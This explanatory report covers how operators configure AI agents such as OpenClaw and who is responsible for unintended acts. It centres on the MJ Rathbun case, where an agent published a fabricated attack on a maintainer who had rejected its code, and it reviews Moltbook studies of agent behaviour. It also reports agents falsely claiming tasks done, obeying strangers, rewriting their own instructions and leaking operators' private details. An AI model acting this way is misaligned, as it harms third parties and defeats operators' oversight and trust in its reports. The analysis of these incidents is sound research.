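# Unintended behaviour in AI agents configured by a human operator, and who is responsible for it

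## What an operator sets in an AI agent, and what is left open

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as produce text, for example by sending an email, editing a file or running a command. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and can change or stop it. Many operators today are private individuals who cannot program. They describe in ordinary sentences what they want the agent to be and do, and the agent then works on their mail, calendar and files.

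AI agents configured by a human operator sometimes do things that nobody wanted. In February 2026, for example, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer. The cause of such an act and the responsibility for it both depend on how much of the agent's behaviour the operator had set.

Operators share that influence with others. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. The framework is the software that connects the model to tools, memory and schedules, and "designers" covers the developer and the framework's makers taken together. A third party is anyone who deals with the agent, or feels its effects, without having authority over it. (Much of the research literature writes "owner" for operator and "provider" for developer.)

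### Model, loop, tools and memory

On its own, a language model can only take in text, called its context, and produce a continuation. The framework gives it a list of tools. When the model's output contains a correctly formatted request for one of them, the framework runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which the model then uses to produce its next output. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents, where the result also goes into memory before the next round.

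Suppose an operator types "Reply to my landlord and confirm Thursday." The model first outputs a request to search the mailbox. The framework runs the search and pastes the landlord's email into the context. The model then writes a reply and requests that it be sent. After the framework sends it, the model tells the operator that the job is done. The operator wrote only the original instruction. The final message is model output like the rest, and nothing in the basic loop checks it against the mailbox. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks. In several cases, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

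An agent's tools also limit how it can respond to a request. One researcher in that study wanted an agent named Ash to delete a single email, but Ash's mail program had no command for that. Ash listed alternatives, including a reset of the whole account, and warned that the reset would erase every email. The researcher chose the reset, and Ash carried it out.

The model retains nothing from one session to the next. For information to carry over, the agent has to write it to a file, and the framework has to load that file into the context of the later session. Another researcher spent about forty minutes after midnight working through email problems with Ash. Before nine the same morning, in a different channel, Ash had no record of the conversation until the researcher pasted in a transcript.

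### The layers behind a single act

Before an operator configures an agent, the developer's training sets the model's internal numbers. The model is trained first on a very large body of text, then in further rounds that teach it to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and keep to a certain manner. An operator can choose a different model but cannot edit the one chosen. Of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, so agents in the same framework started from different training.

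The framework also supplies defaults. OpenClaw writes its own system prompt, the text that opens every run. According to the documentation page *System prompt*, this text includes guidance on using tools, an instruction to keep working on a request until it is finished or blocked, and a short reminder not to seek power or get round oversight. OpenClaw's makers describe the safety text as advisory. To set hard limits, an operator needs rules on which tools the agent may use, a requirement that a person approve certain commands, or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). The operator can turn all of these controls off.

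An agent's configuration consists of the instructions, described character, preferences, permissions and schedule that the operator sets. A sentence such as "never email strangers" makes some outputs less likely, while a permission setting that blocks the mail tool stops the email whatever the model produces. Operators who write only sentences have therefore made some actions less likely without preventing any.

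The operator's configuration is the third layer and the task is the fourth. The task may be a newly typed message or a scheduled instruction. The last layer is whatever the agent reads while working, including web pages, emails from strangers, command output and its own old notes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, treat the configuration files as only one of several inputs to an OpenClaw agent's behaviour. Other inputs include past conversations and, if the agent has access to them, the documents, notes and spreadsheets on the operator's computer, though few people would think of these files as instructions.

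In the landlord example, suppose the operator once wrote "stand up for me" in the agent's character description, and the landlord's email mentions a rent increase in passing. The agent confirms Thursday and adds a threat to withhold the rent. The developer trained the model to write a competent letter of complaint, the framework's default text encourages the agent to follow through, the operator asked it to stand up for them and gave it the task, and the landlord brought up the rent increase. Apart from the training and the hard limits, all of this reached the model as text in a single context, and no part of the software determines which sentence the operator would have wanted to take priority.

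### What the files hold

OpenClaw keeps most of its written configuration in plain text files in one folder, the workspace. Shapira and colleagues describe these files for the February 2026 version.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions: rules, priorities, how to use memory |
| SOUL.md | The agent's persona, tone and boundaries |
| IDENTITY.md | Its name, a short self-description and an emoji |
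| USER.md | The operator's name, time zone and personal notes |
| TOOLS.md | Notes on local tools; guidance only, with no effect on which tools the agent has |
| HEARTBEAT.md | A short checklist for periodic runs |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts, preferences and decisions, for private sessions only |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | A script for the first run, which the agent deletes afterwards |
| Dated files in memory/ | Daily logs |

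SOUL.md matters most for questions of character, and "identity file" refers to it rather than to the much less substantial IDENTITY.md. In the later file map of OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the tool notes have become a section of AGENTS.md and HEARTBEAT.md is no longer listed.

Apart from the daily logs, OpenClaw inserts these files into the model's context on every turn, meaning each time a message or a timer starts the loop. (The later documentation describes loading them every session.) A line about standing up for the operator is therefore in the context both when the agent answers the landlord and when it fixes a spreadsheet. However, OpenClaw cuts off long files, by default at 20,000 characters each, so a rule at the bottom of a very long file may not reach the model. As of May 2026, OpenClaw also gave sub-agents, the temporary helpers that an agent starts for part of a job, only AGENTS.md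 and TOOLS.md, so they did not receive a boundary that the operator had written in SOUL.md.

The operator often writes little of what an agent's files contain. On the first run, the agent asks for a name, a personality and some facts about the user, and fills in files from the answers. AGENTS.md comes with default text written by the framework's makers, and an operator who never opens the file adopts that text without reading it. Under OpenClaw's current *AGENTS.md template*, the agent may do anything the user asked for, including sending messages on the user's behalf, but should ask before any public or outbound action the user did not request. It may also, without asking, tidy its memory files, update documentation, and commit and push its own changes to a code repository.

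By default the agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. The template also directs it to update AGENTS.md when it has learned a lesson, and to add conventions and rules as it finds out what works. After some weeks, an agent may be following instructions that its operator has never seen. This is one cause of drift, a lasting change in behaviour after setup that the operator did not choose.

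### Runs that a timer starts

An OpenClaw agent can begin work without receiving a message. The gateway, the framework's always-on central process, can start a session on a schedule, which is called a scheduled run. Shapira and colleagues describe two mechanisms for this. A heartbeat is a periodic check-in, every thirty minutes by default, at which the gateway prompts the agent to go through HEARTBEAT.md and deal with or report whatever needs attention. If nothing does, the agent returns a fixed code that the framework suppresses, so the operator sees no message. A cron job (named after the Unix scheduler) runs at a set time, for example to send a briefing at seven every morning, and can run in a separate session without the main conversation's history. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* explains that the scheduler runs in the gateway process, outside the model, so the model's output affects what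 happens during a run but not when it starts.

According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a heartbeat in later versions is an ordinary scheduled job, and first-time setup creates one called "Proactive check", which normally runs every half hour. Under the default instructions, the agent checks for things such as urgent email, upcoming appointments and mentions of the operator on social media. The agent therefore starts itself about 48 times a day unless the operator disables or deletes the job.

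Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, is a public example of this. According to Luo and colleagues, the gateway triggers each agent at intervals to work through a checklist of browsing the feed, posting, commenting and voting. Operators influence what appears through the configuration and their other interactions with the agent, but the platform is designed so that they do not write the posts.

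### Which acts count as unintended

An agent's act can match or miss the intentions of two sets of people.

| | The designers intended it | The designers did not intend it |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator intended it** | The operator asks for the day's appointments at seven each morning, and the agent sends them. | The operator has the agent write fake reviews of a rival café. |
| **The operator did not intend it** | The agent interrupts the operator's dinner with a reminder that the framework's default instructions call for and the operator never wanted. | The operator asks the agent to confirm a visit with the landlord, and the agent adds a threat to withhold the rent. |

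An act is unintended if neither the operator nor the designers asked for it, approved it or aimed at it, as with the threat to the landlord. "Intended" means something slightly different for each. Operators often have a particular act in mind, but designers almost never do, since they do not know the operator or the landlord. Designers intended an act if they trained the model towards acts of that sort or wrote them into the defaults.

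The table leaves out third parties. A stranger may email instructions to an agent, and the agent may follow them. Shapira and colleagues saw agents comply with people who had no authority over them. Such an act is unintended in the sense used here, even though the stranger intended it.

An act that no one asked for also differs from one that someone asked for badly. Suppose an operator writes "delete the old lease documents" and the agent deletes the lease still in force because it is three years old. The operator's instruction covers that deletion, and a better-worded one would probably have prevented it. No instruction covers the threat to the landlord. "Stand up for me" made the threat more likely but did not request it. The distinction is less clear when instructions are very broad. An operator who writes "get this increase dropped, whatever it takes" has come close to asking for threats,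 and it would be odd to accept that operator's claim that no one asked for them. But general permission to act is not approval of every act it might cover, and much of the later argument about responsibility concerns how much such permission covers.

### Three senses of "unpredictable"

When people call an agent's act unpredictable, they may mean only that it was *unforeseen*, which is to say that nobody predicted it. An act may be unforeseen only because nobody stopped to think about it. For example, an operator might give an agent full use of a mailbox without considering that it could write to the wrong person. If the agent then does so, the act is unforeseen, even though the operator could have thought of the possibility in five minutes.

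They may mean instead that nobody could have predicted this particular act, with its wording, target and timing. Such an act is *unforeseeable in detail*, as agents' acts very often are. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the model, the computer it runs on and the changing context together determine which tool an agent uses, so identical inputs need not leave identical traces. But an outcome can be unforeseeable in detail without being surprising, like a six on a throw of a die.

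The strongest claim is that the act was *unforeseeable in kind*, meaning that nobody could have predicted that an agent might do this sort of thing at all. This is much harder to defend, and every published test weakens it. Shapira and colleagues chose open-ended probing because it suits the search for "unknown unknowns", where one concrete counterexample is enough to show a weakness. Their catalogue includes the disclosure of private information, destructive commands and runaway use of computing resources. Perhaps some of these surprised people in February 2026, but a developer can hardly call them unforeseeable in kind now. A newcomer who installed an agent last weekend may have a better case, so the claim always needs to specify who could not have foreseen the act, and when.

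An act can be foreseeable in kind but not in detail, and people who say "no one could have seen this coming" tend to confuse the two. Whether the kind was foreseeable also depends on how broadly it is described. "An agent may cause harm" is so broad that it makes everything foreseeable, while "an agent may threaten to withhold rent when confirming a Thursday visit" does little more than restate the act. A useful description falls in between, such as "an agent may make threats in its operator's name when a message it reads contains a dispute". Someone could have tested for that, or required approval before the agent sent such a message.

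### "Emergent" and "autonomous"

An act is emergent, in the sense meant here, when it arises from several layers in combination and none of them specifies it. The threat to the landlord is an example, because it probably would not have occurred if either the line in SOUL.md or the mention of the rent increase had been missing. In practice, it is hard to tell emergent acts from acts that follow a predefined rule, and Gruber and Hilgert regard this difficulty as central to the forensic study of agents. Emergent acts can still be foreseeable, just as traffic jams are predictable even though they emerge from the choices of individual drivers.

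An agent is autonomous to the extent that it acts without a person starting or approving each step. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at L2 on a scale from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy). The agents could send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, but did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to a human, which L3 requires. People initiated most of what the agents did, even though their schedules allowed them to start more on their own, and Ash kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. This may be partly because scheduled jobs often failed to run in the early version of the software, but the pattern persisted after the researchers had fixed their setup.

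Philosophers sometimes use "autonomy" for the capacity to govern oneself by reasons, and someone with that capacity can deserve blame. An agent with a timer and a mail tool can act without anyone approving each step, but this does not imply that capacity, since a thermostat can do the same. Shapira and colleagues use words like "believed" and "refused" only as shorthand for an agent's observable behaviour, and they make no claim about moral agency, inner experience or legal personhood. By "responsibility" they mean the accountability of people and institutions.

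## The MJ Rathbun case of February 2026

MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent that looked for bugs in other people's scientific software and offered to fix them. On 11 February 2026 it published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. The case is unusually well documented because the agent worked in public on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, and its operator later released a statement and the agent's identity file. Shambaugh gathered most of the evidence in a series of four posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He was the target of the attack, but he published the activity data so that others could check it.

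### The code request and the attack

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. His first post, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes a surge of poor contributions written with AI. The maintainers had responded by requiring a human to vouch for any new code and show that they understand it.

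The agent sent matplotlib a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code on GitHub, to replace one function with a faster equivalent in three files. According to the agent's own log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the change cut running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The request addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue", which marks easy tasks for newcomers. Shambaugh had written the issue himself, and says that the write-up and measurements took him longer than the fix would have. He closed the request, saying that the issue was for human contributors.

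The agent then used GitHub's command-line tool to retrieve Shambaugh's profile and past contributions. According to Rathbun's log, it found at least seven accepted performance improvements, one with a gain of 25%, and accused him of hypocrisy by comparing that gain with its own 36%. It published the accusation on its website as "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It also linked to the post under the closed request, with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

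According to Shambaugh, the post attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition, presented invented details as fact, and used personal information from elsewhere online to argue that he was "better than this". It did not address the reason for reserving the issue. The maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the code from a human either.

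Secondary accounts differ slightly on the dates. In the third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh places the attack eight hours into a continuous stretch of activity from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The other dates can be worked out from this.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February, evening | The stretch of activity begins |
| 11 February | The agent publishes the attack |
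| By 12 February | The agent posts an apology, and Shambaugh publishes his first account |
| 13 February, morning | The stretch ends, after 59 hours |
| About 17 February | The operator comes forward anonymously, six days after the attack |

Longterm Wiki dates the code request to 10 February, but in the agent's log the request and the attack are within two hours of each other. A time zone difference would reconcile the two accounts.

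The attack persuaded many readers. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair, which it had to withdraw because an AI tool had made up quotations attributed to Shambaugh.

### What the operator had set up

According to the operator's statement, the agent was meant to act as an "autonomous scientific coder" that would find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator thought of this as a social experiment.

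The operator told the agent to create scheduled jobs for almost everything and to manage them itself. Through these jobs, the agent checked for mentions of its name, looked for new projects, submitted code and answered comments. An ordinary OpenClaw agent also wakes on a timer, but this one chose most of its scheduled tasks itself.

The agent had a blog because the operator wanted to read about its work without receiving messages. The operator told it to post often and to document its dealings on GitHub, so before it encountered Shambaugh it already had a place to publish and a standing instruction to write about exchanges like theirs. The dispute is over whether anyone specifically requested the post about him.

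The operator supervised the agent day to day with messages of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". Under OpenClaw's template, the agent is supposed to ask first. An operator who keeps sending that reply trains it not to, at least while the messages remain in its context or notes. This may have affected the agent's behaviour as much as anything in the identity file.

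The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent dealt with. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator also switched between models from several developers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

Because of that rotation, the public record does not show which model wrote the attack. Shambaugh argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if asked on their websites. A commenter on his post objected that people would ask for an emotional response to discrimination, not a "hit piece". The objection also applies to an undirected agent, which may start from a complaint about unfair treatment and work towards a blog post without producing anything that looks like a request to harass someone.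 Without the model's name, nobody can test how it would have responded to either wording.

### The identity file

The operator published a file that was purportedly the agent's SOUL.md. Much of it adapts the version that comes with OpenClaw. This is clear from comparing it with the default lines that Shambaugh quotes and with *SOUL.md* (2026), a user's copy of what appears to be the stock file.

| Subject | Stock file | MJ Rathbun's file |
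|---|---|---|
| What the agent is | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | "Have opinions." The agent is free to disagree. | "Have strong opinions." The agent should stop hedging and commit. |
| Solving problems | "Be resourceful before asking." | "Be resourceful." The agent should always try to work things out first. |
| Manner | Help without pleasantries | "Just answer", also without pleasantries |
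| Changes to the file | "This file is yours to evolve." | The same |

The edits mostly strengthen what was already there. They change permission to have opinions into an order to have strong ones, and they describe the agent as a god instead of as becoming someone.

Other lines in the file are more combative. "Don't stand down" tells the agent to push back when it is right and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". "Champion Free Speech" tells it always to support the First Amendment to the US constitution. "Call things out" calls for bluntness when the user is about to do something stupid. Like most of the lines about tone, "Call things out" concerns the agent's manner towards its own user. "Don't stand down" covers anyone the agent meets, and it fits rather well when a maintainer rejects correct code for a reason unrelated to the code.

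The file also contains restraints. One line reads "Charm over cruelty", and a section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibits the agent from being an asshole or leaking private information. Everything else is "fair game". The operator therefore prohibited bad conduct in general terms, but the agent published the attack anyway. The prohibition is weak because it leaves the agent to judge what counts as being an asshole, while the rest of the file describes someone who is right, important and under pressure from bullies. Given that description, a public denunciation could be seen as standing up to prejudice, which is how the agent's post presented it.

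Shambaugh is struck mainly by how ordinary the file is. It contains no instruction to retaliate and no jailbreak, the elaborate text people use to get a model past its safety training. He quotes another writer, Theahura, who calls it "a very tame configuration". That is fair compared with a jailbreak, but the file looks less tame next to the stock version. Anyone who gave the same page to a new employee would expect some arguments.

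### Whether the operator directed the attack

In his final post, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh gives personal estimates, made without calculation, of the likelihood of three explanations. He gives 75% to the agent having acted without the operator instructing it, or reviewing or approving its post. He gives 20% to the operator having ordered the attack, or having expected and approved it, and 5% to a human having posed as an agent.

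The attack would count as unintended behaviour only if the operator neither ordered nor approved it. Otherwise, the operator used the agent to harass someone.

Shambaugh's 75% figure covers a wide range of operator involvement. His second post, *More Things Have Happened*, grouped a person who writes retaliation into the identity file with a person who orders the attack. In his final post, an operator who writes a combative file and then leaves the agent alone comes under "autonomous operation". The figure therefore concerns whether the operator directed this particular attack, and it would be no lower if the operator had done a great deal to make such an attack likely.

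The activity record counts heavily against a human impostor. After Shambaugh asked for help, Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to reconstruct the account's behaviour, and Shambaugh extended it with more complete data. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the code request, the attack and the apology all fall within that period. The research and the posts of about 1,000 words each also came too quickly for someone working by hand. They contained invented facts and had the usual marks of model prose, such as heavy bolding, many headers and an unvarying tone. (Shambaugh tried a time-of-day analysis as well, but thought that it mostly showed when American users were awake and writing to the agent.)

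On the other hand, Shambaugh notes that no attack of this type had happened before. He also cites a Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. He says it is unclear whether that figure includes people who prompt a real agent to post. If it does, it is stronger evidence that an operator directed the agent than that a person posed as one.

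The same activity record is much less useful for telling a directed agent from an undirected one. An operator could have sent one short message at any point in those 59 hours, and the agent would then have done the research and writing at the same speed and in the same style. Shambaugh himself lists this opportunity among the evidence that the operator directed the agent. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes, is less focused than the agent's posts, and uses curly apostrophes where the posts use straight ones. These differences suggest that a person wrote the statement in a word processor and a model wrote the attack, but a model would also have written the attack if the operator had ordered it.

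The remaining evidence on whether the operator directed the attack is fairly thin. The operator denies instructing the attack or reading it before publication, but has an obvious interest in saying so. The agent wrote on GitHub that advice to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the incident. But in the same comment it said that MJ, its own name, had deployed it and given the advice. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against relying on it much, though he includes it as evidence in his final post. Shapira and colleagues found that agents' reports about themselves are unreliable.

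Motive is somewhat better evidence. Nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral, and someone who wanted to cause trouble would probably have chosen more targets and not had the agent apologise. Shambaugh also sees the attack staying online after the apology as a sign that no operator was present, but an operator who approved of the post would have left it up too.

Shambaugh points to the operator's anonymity, six-day silence and half-hearted apology as evidence that the operator directed the agent. The Decoder quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Excitement about OpenClaw had also given operators a reason to exaggerate how independent their agents were. Someone launched a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN within two hours of the story taking off on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists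 were probably behind it.

Others were cautious from the start. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but pointed out that an operator can easily prompt an agent to do such things while staying in full control. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found some of those alarmed by the story too credulous. A reader commenting on the final post as Évelyne argued that the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other writing, and suspected it came from a person who identified with the character and took the rejection badly.

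Assuming a real agent wrote the post, Shambaugh considers an undirected attack nearly four times as likely as a directed one. The evidence does lean that way, mainly because the configuration and the rejection together are enough to explain the post without any further order. But such a high ratio is hard to account for when most of the forensic evidence fits both explanations equally well.

### Who wrote the combative lines

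If nobody directed the attack, the operator may still have written the identity file more or less as published. In that case, Shambaugh regards the attack as a predictable result of negligence or apathy, even if the operator did not intend it. Alternatively, the agent may have edited the file into that state over time, which would make this a case of drift. Shambaugh does not divide his 75% estimate between these two possibilities.

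The spelling errors are the best evidence that a human wrote the file, because language models rarely write "Your a scientific programming God!" or "1st ammendment" unprompted. The file also tells the agent to inform the user of any change to it, so the operator would have heard about edits if the agent followed that instruction. The operator also has a reason to play down their own part.

There is also evidence that the agent edited the file itself. The stock file contains text inviting the agent to update it, and many of the lines read as if a model wrote them. One line, "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", is in the agent's voice, which is an odd way for an operator to write an instruction. The operator also reported connecting the agent to Moltbook early on, where it would have read a large amount of other agents' output.

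The operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. The free-speech line misspells "amendment", which suggests that a person typed at least that part and makes the operator's uncertainty about it difficult to explain. Perhaps the operator wrote a rough version and forgot it, or a model expanded a note and kept the error.

Shambaugh thinks the operator initially wrote several lines of the file, the agent added and changed others, and the operator monitored the result only loosely. A dated history of the file would largely settle who wrote what. Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward, but the operator released only a single version. That version may differ from the one in the agent's context on 11 February, because the agent could edit the file in the days that followed.

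### Six more days, and what is still missing

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. By the operator's own account, the agent had sent messages about the negative reaction to its comment on the matplotlib request, and the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

The statement gives no reason for the delay. Shambaugh guesses that the operator saw the story spread and was too interested in the experiment to end it. Whichever account of the attack is right, the delay affects how much blame the operator deserves, because the operator could have stopped the agent at any time and had by then heard about the complaints. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. The account was no longer active by the time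 of his final post.

The evidence has several gaps. The operator is anonymous, and although Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and demographic group, he withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. The identity file is unverified. The agent published a matching copy, without the last several lines, in a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", but the operator could upload to the same blog, so the match is not independent confirmation. Most importantly, the public activity data cover only GitHub. They do not include the records that could show whether somebody gave an order: the operator's messages to the agent, the contexts the models received and the agent's memory files.

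The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry for the case, *MJ Rathbun*. In September 2026 the entry still listed the deployer as unknown and the underlying model as unidentified, although such entries can easily go out of date.

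## How much of an agent's behaviour its operator's settings determine

Nobody can rerun the MJ Rathbun episode with a milder SOUL.md to see whether the agent would still have attacked Scott Shambaugh. To measure what a setting does, researchers need many agents, or several that differ in one known respect. In 2026 a few groups ran such studies, mostly on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Their results appear to conflict. In one experiment, the average length of an agent's texts varied 28-fold depending on its identity file. In a survey of 148,000 agents, the agents' posts had almost no measurable connection to the characters described in their public profiles.

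### Moltbook as a place to study agents

Moltbook works much like Reddit, with communities that the agents form themselves. Meta bought it in March 2026. It suits research because the posts are public and because thousands of unrelated people configured the agents for their own reasons.

Most of Moltbook's registered agents are inactive, however. On 2 February, five days after its launch, the site displayed about 1.6 million registered agents, but Luo and colleagues found only 20,894 that had posted. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65.6% of posts in the first month received no comments and that 85.6% of agents took part in a single community. Some accounts are run by humans posing as agents. Posting is also a small and fairly harmless part of what an agent with access to email and a command line can do, so Moltbook is more useful for studying how agents write than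 for studying whether they would delete the wrong files.

### The Columbia experiment

For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), Wilson, Dang and colleagues at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. One agent kept OpenClaw's stock files as a control. Four had a different personality file (SOUL.md), four had extra rules at the end of AGENTS.md, and four ran on a different model. All the agents except those last four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

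A timer woke each agent about every twenty minutes, for roughly 400 sessions in total. All thirteen worked through the same checklist in HEARTBEAT.md: answer replies, read the feed, comment on three posts, vote, follow other agents, and write a post "if inspired". None of them could edit its own SOUL.md, which ruled out one source of drift.

| Agent | What set it apart | Mean words per text | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities |
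|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Stock files | 91.9 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Identity file: cryptic, speaks rarely | 9.3 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | Identity file: unpacks every idea | 261.5 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Identity file: argues against consensus | 122.1 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | Identity file: reflects others' tone | 84.3 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Opus | Model: Claude Opus 4.7 | 215.9 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Sonnet | Model: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 190.9 | 20.2 | 1 |
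| Qwen | Model: Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144.5 | 13.6 | 6 |
| GPT | Model: GPT 5.4 | 95.6 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Maverick | Rules: free to act, keeps memory | 89.0 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter | Rules: free to act, no memory | 66.2 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: cautious, keeps memory | 84.5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Ghost | Rules: cautious, no memory | 93.2 | 7.0 | 11 |

Mean length ranged from 9.3 to 261.5 words across the identity files, but only from 92 to 216 across the five models. The operating rules had little effect on length. Wilson and colleagues call the identity file "the dominant behavioral lever" in their summary, but in their detailed comparison they conclude that no layer dominates on every measure.

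The wording of the files explains much of the spread. Oracle's file contained the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph", while Explainer's described someone who believes that every idea deserves to be fully unpacked. These are more or less instructions about length, and the agents followed them. Contrarian's and Mirror's files did not mention length, and their averages of 122 and 84 words differ by less than the averages of the models that wrote the most and the least. An operator can therefore have a very large effect on a feature that the file mentions, but the choice of model had more effect on length when the file did not mention it.

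Other features fit the same pattern. Oracle's file prohibited questions, and Oracle asked none. Contrarian disagreed about three times as often as the control, though that count includes ordinary words such as "but" and "however". Contrarian also used more hedging phrases, such as "perhaps" and "I think", than any of the other twelve agents, even though its file described it as intellectually confident.

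The trigger message probably made the identity files seem more influential than they would be in ordinary use. At every session, the control and personality agents received an automatic message telling them to "engage per your SOUL.md personality". This happened 400 times a week, and few operators remind their agents of their personality that often. The model group received a neutral message and the rules group a reminder to follow AGENTS.md, so comparisons between groups mix the effect of the setting with that of the message. This is less of a problem for comparisons within a group.

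Settings had a much less consistent effect on which communities the agents used. Ghost's rules told it to think carefully before joining new communities, to prefer short responses, and to stay out when uncertain. It nevertheless wrote the longest texts of the four rules agents and appeared in eleven communities, more than any other agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost, which had no memory, formed no habit of returning to the same communities. But Drifter had no memory either, and it used only five. It is also unclear how much the two agents forgot, because the researchers wiped their memory files but OpenClaw kept one continuous session running for each agent.

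Wilson and colleagues also attribute the control's wide range to the default configuration rather than to the model, but their own results are evidence against this. Sonnet and GPT had the same default files as the control and stayed in a single community, while the control visited eight. The difference must be due to the model, the different trigger message, or chance.

Chance is hard to exclude anywhere in the table, because each setting had only one agent. Four hundred sessions give a good picture of that one Ghost, but a second Ghost might have settled into a single community on the first morning and stayed there. The sessions are not 400 independent trials, since each agent carried material over from one to the next. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference between 9 and 261 words, which is large and closely matches the instructions. It could more easily explain the difference between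 five communities and eleven.

### Agents that resemble their operators

Luo and colleagues compared existing Moltbook agents with the people who had set them up. Moltbook asks an operator to claim an agent with a post on Twitter/X, which publicly links the two accounts. The researchers removed these claiming posts and discarded accounts with nothing else to analyse, which left 10,659 agent-operator pairs.

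The study measured 43 features of the agents' posts and their operators' tweets. Six features concerned topics, such as cryptocurrency or philosophy, seven concerned values, including political leaning and moral vocabulary, twelve concerned sentiment and emotion, and eighteen concerned style, such as average word and sentence length. If agents reflect their operators, an operator who writes unusually long sentences should tend to have an agent that does the same. This pattern held across a wide range of features, and agents were closer to their own operators than to randomly chosen users. Each pair had an average of only about four agent posts and six or seven tweets, so a pattern that is clear across ten thousand pairs may not be visible in any one of them.

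An agent may resemble its operator because the operator deliberately configured it that way, or because it picked up the operator's language and concerns from conversations and files during everyday use. Luo and colleagues consider everyday use more likely. Agents with no public bio, the optional description on a Moltbook profile, still tended to resemble their operators. Agent-operator pairs that were alike in one group of features also tended to be alike in others, whereas configuring only an agent's tone should make it resemble its operator only in tone.

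Neither finding is conclusive, because Luo and colleagues could see agents' public bios but not their SOUL.md or USER.md files. An agent with an empty profile may have pages of private configuration. A single line in that configuration, such as "write the way I do", could also make an agent resemble its operator in topics, values and style at once. But it seems unlikely that thousands of operators wrote such a line, and everyday use probably explains at least part of the resemblance for most of them.

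The direction of influence is less certain than Luo and colleagues claim. They argue that agents cannot have shaped their operators' tweets because the tweets came first. But they collected each operator's most recent tweets on 7 February, without excluding any written after the agent was created. Some operators presumably tweeted about their agents that week, which would make operators and agents look more alike in topics such as AI but would do less to explain similar sentence lengths.

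The same study found that 34.6% of the agents had disclosed sensitive personal information about their operators that was not in the public profile, including details of their jobs, health problems and financial difficulties. A language model identified the disclosures, and Luo and colleagues report that the results withstood checks for classification errors. Agents that resembled their operators more closely disclosed slightly more often, with the probability of disclosure rising by 1.32 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the overall resemblance score. This is small relative to the base rate, so resemblance is a poor predictor of which agents will disclose such information. Still, one would expect this pattern if agents pick up both their operators' manner and private information from the same conversations.

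An agent's behaviour can reflect its operator without the operator having intended it. Suppose an operator spends an evening with an agent drafting letters about an unpaid debt. Two days later a timer starts the agent, and it writes a post on Moltbook about how it feels to help someone who is afraid of opening the mail. The subject and perhaps some of the phrasing come from the operator, but the operator never asked for the post and would have forbidden it if asked. The stock SOUL.md from spring 2026, which Wilson and colleagues reproduce, includes the line "Private things stay private. Period." An operator who left that line in place had, if anything, approved an instruction against such a post.

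This also means that if an agent's angry post sounds like its operator, the resemblance doesn't prove that the operator ordered it. The agent may have picked up the tone from several weeks of exposure to the operator's anger.

### Agents that stray from their public profiles

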